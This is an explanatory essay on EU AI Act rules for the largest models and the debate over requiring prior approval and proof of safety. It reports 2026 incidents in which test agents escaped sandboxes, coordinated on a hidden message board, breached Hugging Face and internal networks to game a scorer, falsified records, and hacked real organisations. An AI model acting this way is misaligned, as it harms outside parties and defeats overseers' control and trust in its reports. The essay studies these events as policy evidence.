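# Should the largest AI models face compulsory adversarial testing and proof of safety under EU law?

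## What EU law already asks of the largest models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it covers particular products and uses, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the large models on which companies build many of those products, and it sets stricter rules for the most capable ones, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them show dangerous abilities, behave harmfully or get round their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose. They do not have to convince a public authority that a model is safe before releasing it, and whether EU law should also require this is disputed.

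### Which models fall under the strict rules

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the finished products. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview, sets out four levels of risk for systems, based on what people use them for. A tool that scores exams or screens job applicants counts as "high-risk" whatever model it uses. The Act applies the label "systemic risk" to a model because of what the model can do, and this label carries different duties from "high-risk".

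Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. A harm that older and weaker models cause just as readily therefore appears to fall outside the definition, however serious it is.

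A model's capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

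The threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs to the class. A model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a model trained with less compute can still qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for such decisions. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 51 also requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and whether 10^25 still identifies the right models is contested.

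Article 52, in the European Commission's text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the developer to demonstrate this based on the model's capabilities. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must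 also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### The four duties

Article 53 requires developers to document their general-purpose models, and Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models.

The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

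Article 55 describes these large tasks only briefly. It sets no pass mark for the tests and no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, and it doesn't specify whether the developer's own staff or outsiders do the testing. Most of the detail has to come from elsewhere. A developer can rely on an official code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

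The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and the AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the office's preferred first step, even now that it has stronger tools. It also reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice.

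### One model under the Code of Practice

The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which was published in July 2025 and is voluntary to sign. Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs led nine months of drafting. In an accompanying statement, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, and they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it would cover.

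Suppose a signatory plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It knows from its plan that the model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission can start before training does. It must confirm a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it judges and manages systemic risk, no later than four weeks after notifying and no later than two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. During training, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as after a given amount of compute or at a new stage of development.

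Before release comes a full assessment. The developer must always examine four risks that the chapter specifies:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that lets less skilled people attempt them;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
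- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks, working from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluates the model, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate need not be a number; a grid entry of "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact is acceptable.

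Evaluations must include open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody expected. Developers must try to bring out the most the model can do, known as elicitation, with at least as much effort as people who might misuse it. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Test teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and methods. If the case for release relies on safeguards, such as trained refusals or filters, the developer must also test how well they withstand attack.

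Next the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code gives it wide discretion. Under Measure 4.1 the developer sets its own acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, these must be measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For biological weapons, for example, a developer might set one tier at helping a novice follow known methods and a higher one at helping an expert devise something new. The developer must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people circumvent. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure or formula.

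Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. A developer that released a model against its own finding would clearly breach this commitment. But the developer chooses the scale, the cut-off and the margin, and makes the final judgement. The AI Office sees the criteria in the Framework and can question them, but the developer does not need its agreement to proceed.

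Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by qualified external evaluators in addition to the developer's own. The chapter requires these evaluators to be independent, meaning that they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer chooses them and must explain its choice. The requirement for external evaluation has two exceptions. The first applies when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The developer must then count the missing outside check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

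Appendix 2 explains that phrase. The developer compares its new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. To pass, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. If the model passes, the developer does not need an external evaluation for that risk, and if it passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its paperwork.

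The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model already on the market, and its benchmark condition excludes most models that advance the state of the art. Its weakness is in which models can serve as the reference. A model qualifies if it has been through the Code's full assessment, or if it was on the market before the chapter appeared and the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A chain of exemptions can therefore begin with a model that never went through the assessment. The developer must still give a written justification for the comparison, which the AI Office can check.

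A signatory makes that defence to the AI Office in a document called the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the safety margin it applied. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision. Other measures require the report to include the evaluation results, a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators.

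A developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, so the report can arrive on release day. It can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the developer is proceeding and describe anything that changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results. A model can therefore be in public use for about three weeks while the regulator has the developer's case for its safety but not the test data.

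Obligations continue after release. The developer monitors the model in use and gives external evaluators free access to it for further study, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It revises the Model Report when something undermines the justification and, for its most capable models, normally every six months. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

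### Testing, justifying and proving

A law might require a developer to test a model, to justify its release in writing, or to prove to an authority before release that it is safe. These three requirements are easily confused.

A developer that has tested properly and documented the results has met a duty to test, even if the results are alarming, though a separate duty to reduce the risk may then apply. A duty to justify requires more, because the developer must also connect the results to a conclusion and show the reasoning to a reader who may find it weak. The developer can still release the model if the regulator is slow or unsure. This is the practical difference from a duty to prove, which keeps the model off the market until the regulator agrees, an arrangement known as prior approval. The regulator might accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system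 is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the strictest version, it would require a formal proof, which is a mathematical derivation that a computer can check.

Article 55 makes testing compulsory for every systemic-risk model, and the Code adds the written justification for developers who sign it. Neither requires developers to prove safety before release, although a few provisions resemble such a duty. Under Article 52, a developer seeking exemption from the special duties must demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk, but if it fails, it can still release the model and comply with those duties. A developer outside the Code must demonstrate adequate means of complying with the four duties, but it does not have to wait for the Commission's verdict before release. The chapter lists "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one example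 of safeguards that a developer might use.

The Act does require some products to be approved before they go on sale. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, chiefly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. It also added Article 75(1e), as the consolidated list in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This article makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, where the Act already calls for a third-party assessment. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Independent assessment bodies do the work on the Commission's behalf and must verify that the system meets the requirements and may go on sale. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, an emotion-recognition product could therefore need an outside body's approval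 even though the far more capable model inside it does not.

The amending regulation left the duties on the largest models in place. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, 91 to 93 or 101, and the law firm Steptoe concluded in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models. It did reword the rule on how the Commission assesses codes of practice and add a promise of adequate resources for the AI Office.

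### What the Commission can do

The Act relies on supervision rather than prior approval, and the Commission has had the powers to carry it out since 2 August 2026. These powers are set out in Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, as published by the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. If that information is not enough, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate at EU level, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

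*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies how deep that access goes. The European Commission can ask for the model's parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, and to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the point on measures to secure compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so it does not cover the duty to test. If a developer skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission would have to use the other measures or a fine.

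Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. In each case, the European Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take into account any commitments the developer has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

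The Commission has one power it can use before a model is released. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs grounds of urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to a block on release, but unlike prior approval, it requires the Commission to make the case, and to do so before release. The Commission would have limited information at that point. The AI Office will have received the notification and, if the developer is a signatory, the Framework with its acceptance criteria. The assessment of the model itself may not arrive until release day, unless the Commission has asked for documents sooner.

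## The case for making developers prove safety before release

Supporters of prior approval want the developer to have to justify releasing a model, instead of the Commission having to justify stopping it, as it does now.

Researchers were already making this case while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and that its abilities spread easily. It proposed safety standards enforced by a regulator, with licensing as one option for enforcement. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) went further and proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) explicitly placed the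 burden of proof on developers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the founding work on the methods behind today's models, and their co-author Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

To prove a model safe, the developer would have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that there is none, whether by a safety case or by something stricter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also favours an affirmative approach, and recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

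Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The largest models could cause harms that nobody can undo, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. The developer collects much of the gain from a release, while people who had no say in it bear much of the risk.
3. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, and can find out more at lower cost.
4. Whoever exposes others to a grave risk, profits from it and holds the evidence should show that the risk is acceptable before taking it.
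5. So a model above the threshold should stay off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough.

Critics dispute every step of this argument. Until the summer of 2026, both sides argued mostly from analogies and thought experiments. Since then, they have also had some actual events to discuss.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack practice targets inside a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the outside world. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from theirs. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

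In May, during training, an agent (a model working on a task with tools such as a command line) needed files from the internet that it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the internet.

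People at OpenAI saw parts of this. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

A day later the agents had a new message board and a new way out. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the platform's software to run their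 own code on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Other agents broke into OpenAI's own research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert about the company's internal network on 19 July, and staff linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

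The agents were trying to cheat on a test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours they had a general method for deriving the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, though some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared credentials. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, and the effort gained the agents nothing. Some tried to falsify records of what they had done, though they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A few declined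 to take part, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, making up three incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more ordinary failure than models forcing their way out. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor Irregular, although the prompt stated that they had none.

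In the most serious incident, the fictional company Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that everything around it was staged. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing.

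Meta has also reported that one of its own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the harm could be irreversible

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. The other main danger is misuse, since a model might help someone start a pandemic. The argument can hold even if both are unlikely. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after another year of checks, brings a benefit B and carries a probability p of a loss L that the checks would have prevented. Releasing now is worthwhile only if p × L is smaller than B. If the loss would be 100,000 times the benefit, p has to be below 1 in 100,000, and checks that find nothing alarming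 may fall well short of establishing that.

One objection is that, if L is large enough, the calculation rules out every release, including those of many past models that caused no catastrophe. Supporters can answer that p varies enormously between models. A developer can easily defend a model by showing that it can neither plan nor carry out an attack, so the burden of proof grows with the model's abilities. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases, because nobody knows p for the most capable models to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield only "a very broad plausible range". Delay can also do irreversible harm, if a model would have helped to find a treatment that patients needed that year.

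How far do the break-ins raise p? OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. In a letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other advocacy groups went further, writing that advanced AI clearly presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The incidents do establish several things that sceptics could once call speculative. Agents got past containment that a leading company thought adequate. Hundreds of them coordinated and attacked outsiders without being told to do either. OpenAI also found that some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Theorists of existential risk have long predicted something like this, arguing that power is useful for almost any goal.

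It is still a long step from these incidents to extinction. The agents were pursuing a better test score, and Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". OpenAI began stopping the test runs as soon as it had traced the activity, and by 23 July it had locked away the parameters of the models most involved. A catastrophe would require a system that people cannot switch off, or damage that is complete before they try. The agents were also running without the usual protections. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model for days or weeks, but weak evidence that they could lose it permanently.

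Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, neither the developer nor the Commission can recall the copies. The case for judging the safety of these models before release therefore does not depend on any view about extinction.

### Who gains, who bears the risk, and who knows

The complaint that developers gain while others bear the risk is a familiar one in economics. A factory that pollutes a river makes too much of its product because people downstream bear some of the harm. In the summer of 2026, those who bore the risk from AI developers were Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude broke into, none of which had agreed to take part in a test.

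Developers do bear some of the cost. They face lawsuits, lost customers and, in the EU, fines. After its incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. The public also shares in the gains. Supporters' best reply is that lawsuits and fines come after the harm, and that no company has the assets to compensate for a pandemic. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told The Next Web, in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, that companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred". Liability might therefore work well for small, recoverable harms, but it is weaker for very large ones.

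OpenAI's record casts doubt on the view that developers know their models best. Its security leaders took weeks to grasp the significance of the message board after colleagues had seen it. Anthropic's models had been inside other people's systems since April without the company's knowledge. If developers know this little, requiring them to prove safety may produce little more than confidently worded paperwork.

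But the authorities knew even less. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The argument requires only that the developer can find out more easily than anyone else. It has the transcripts, the model and the staff who trained it. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run it on those tests. It later concluded that the version in use by late August, after its investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A rule that made release depend on knowing such things would have given the company a stronger reason to check.

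A better objection is that the developer has an interest in the outcome and will choose what to show. In Greenblatt's account, for example, OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and did not fund the work, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, and covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July. Even if developers must prove safety, someone independent still needs to check their evidence.

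### From the premises to a bar on release

The mismatch between gains and risks and the developer's better knowledge are reasons to make the developer explain itself, but they do not establish that the model must wait for approval. The Code of Practice already requires its signatories to explain themselves through the Model Report. The risk of irreversible harm could justify going further and barring release until approval. If the authority could withdraw a bad model without much difficulty or harm, it could allow the release and correct mistakes later. The case for requiring approval therefore depends on the premise about irreversible harm, which has the least direct evidence of the premises.

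Critics add that nobody knows how to prove a large model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. Russell would not accept this as an excuse. In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), he favours building systems that are safe by design over building powerful systems and then trying to make them safe. On this view, a developer's inability to tell whether its model is safe is a reason to wait. This reply is only partly convincing, because a standard that no model can meet does not separate dangerous models from the rest and gives developers no reward for safer designs. Prior approval therefore needs a demanding standard that developers can meet.

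The argument also assumes that danger begins at release, and the break-ins are evidence against this. The model that did most of the damage at OpenAI was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, had been through a form of approval. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and news of the government's go-ahead for a broad launch came on 8 July. That was the day the agents set up their second message board. The officials may have judged the commercial product correctly, since the agents were running with reduced safeguards. But a safety check at release does not cover what happens in the laboratory. It could even increase the danger there, because developers would run more of these laboratory tests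 in order to pass it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes oversight that would begin before release, at the training stage. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs. As models became more capable, companies would have to submit a structured case that the run itself was acceptably safe, covering the capabilities they expected, their security and their testing plans. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs before they began, and separately authorise release. Belfield suggests enforcing this by allowing only companies that comply to accumulate advanced chips.

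Before training, there is no model to examine, and forecasts of its abilities may be badly wrong. Much of the safety case would therefore have to cover how the laboratory isolates agents, who watches them, and who can stop a run. Those would have been the right questions to ask about the failures of July 2026.

### The comparison with medicines and nuclear plants

Defenders of prior approval often point out that it is normal in other fields. A company may not sell a medicine in the EU until a public authority has authorised it, and the company must supply the evidence. A nuclear plant operator needs a licence and must argue that the plant is safe. Belfield adds rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. These examples show that requiring proof of safety in advance is not extreme in itself.

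Advocates tend to overlook another way that medicine supports their argument. Authorities approve clinical trials before they start, because the testing can hurt people, and they review the drug again before it goes on sale. Since the break-ins, similar checks on AI, before testing and again before release, seem less far-fetched.

The comparison with medicines weakens because a model's risks are harder for a regulator to estimate. A drug is a fixed substance, taken at a stated dose for a stated condition. Researchers can give it to several thousand patients, compare them with others who did not get it, and estimate how often it harms people like them. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its users write new instructions and attach new tools every day. Some users also try to make it do harm, which drug trials do not have to account for. The regulator would have no comparable sample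 of future uses from which to estimate the danger.

Nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor, can list most of the ways it might fail, and have failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody can yet explain in that way why a large model does what it does. Belfield instead bases the nuclear comparison on the supply chain. Very large training runs need enormous, visible facilities, and one to three companies control many of the steps in making the chips, fewer than for nuclear goods. This is relevant to whether a government could enforce a rule, but not to whether developers could meet it. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

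The comparison shows that society is willing to put the burden of proof on producers when errors are serious, but not that the evidence needed to meet that burden exists.

### Approval and blocking powers in three US bills

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had written versions of this argument into draft legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

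| | Who tests the model | What release depends on | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block a dangerous model | An earlier draft had fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Power to block dangerous models |
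| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use as well as release | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency halting orders; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

The fines come from a July summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the sponsor of FRONTIER, which she has since revised.

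Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE AI as the strongest of the three, but MONITOR goes furthest on the burden of proof because it is the only full licensing scheme, in which no model can be released without government approval. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, explained in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and wanted independent monitors inside the companies. Under SAFE AI, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, models must meet the government's standards, but the Secretary has to intervene to stop a release. SAFE AI also requires testing before a company uses a model internally, so it could have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, which MONITOR's approval requirement would have missed. Most of SAFE AI's provisions would take 18 months to start,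 a long time at the present rate of progress, though its emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

Developers have been lobbying over the same question. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

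### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control.

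This has the same logic as prior approval, since development stops at the limit unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. The people proposing it would carry that burden themselves. Because the limits depend on what a model can do and not on whether it is on sale, they could also apply to a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. But limits that companies agree among themselves are not law, and if each company judged its own safeguards, the situation would be the same as under the Code of Practice today.

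The limits also need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay under the agreed limit while its models kept gaining the abilities the limit was meant to control.

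## The case for compulsory testing without prior approval

Many people who want binding rules for the largest models would still let developers decide whether to release them. They think the law should make developers test their models, explain in writing why they consider the risks acceptable, and report serious incidents. The authority would step in afterwards if it found a problem. They argue that nobody can yet say what would prove a model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban or a formality. They see compulsory disclosure as the way to gather the evidence a stricter rule would need.

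EU law already works roughly like this, and the best-known defenders of this approach are the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they rate the chapter above any comparable framework and hope that global standards will build on it. They also say that effective supervision requires, among other things, a review of the chapter about every two years, a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

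The chapter's drafters were filling in the details of a law that contains no licensing scheme for models, and they mention "challenging legal constraints", so the chapter should not be read as a considered rejection of prior approval. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had co-written the 2024 call to put the burden of proof on developers. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, was the lead author of the 2023 paper that discussed licensing. Some defenders of the present rules may regard them as only a first stage.

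The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported to the state's governor in 2025, did much to shape this position in the United States. Its report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. State senator Scott Wiener, whose earlier bill SB 1047 had failed, then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to reflect the report's findings.

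### The lack of an agreed standard

AI has no safety standard like aviation's. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) converts to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they know how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model of a given ability would contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Henry Papadatos, the article's author, wants regulators to set explicit risk limits eventually, but thinks they are hard to define for every risk while the field is so young.

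Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. They then calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the 12 policies for each criterion. It would reach 75% on governance (who decides, who advises and who audits) but only 39% on risk analysis (how much risk is too much and how to measure it). They suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet.

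If that is right, the immaturity of the science is a good reason not to demand a numerical proof of safety. But it hardly justifies allowing a model's release without sign-off from a named executive and a check of the work by an independent auditor, both of which a regulator could require today.

Ready-made tests are not enough. *Bench-2-CoP*, a study from August 2025, compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the Code's list of risks. It reports that the vast majority of the questions tested for just three tendencies, with heavy attention to bias and hallucination, and that whole categories of risk went untested. A developer could therefore submit many test results that had little to do with the dangers the law addresses.

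The Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully, which gives some support to the reply that ignorance is a reason to wait. But the Code applies that principle to how developers look for risks, and lets them decide whether to release a model.

### A ban or a formality

If the law demanded proof of safety anyway, applying it literally would ban the models, as critics fear, and the regulator would have to explain why similar models were already on sale. More probably, under pressure from companies and governments, the regulator would accept whatever evidence the leading developers could produce. Approval would then mean little, and it might do harm, because a developer whose model caused a disaster could point out that the regulator had approved it.

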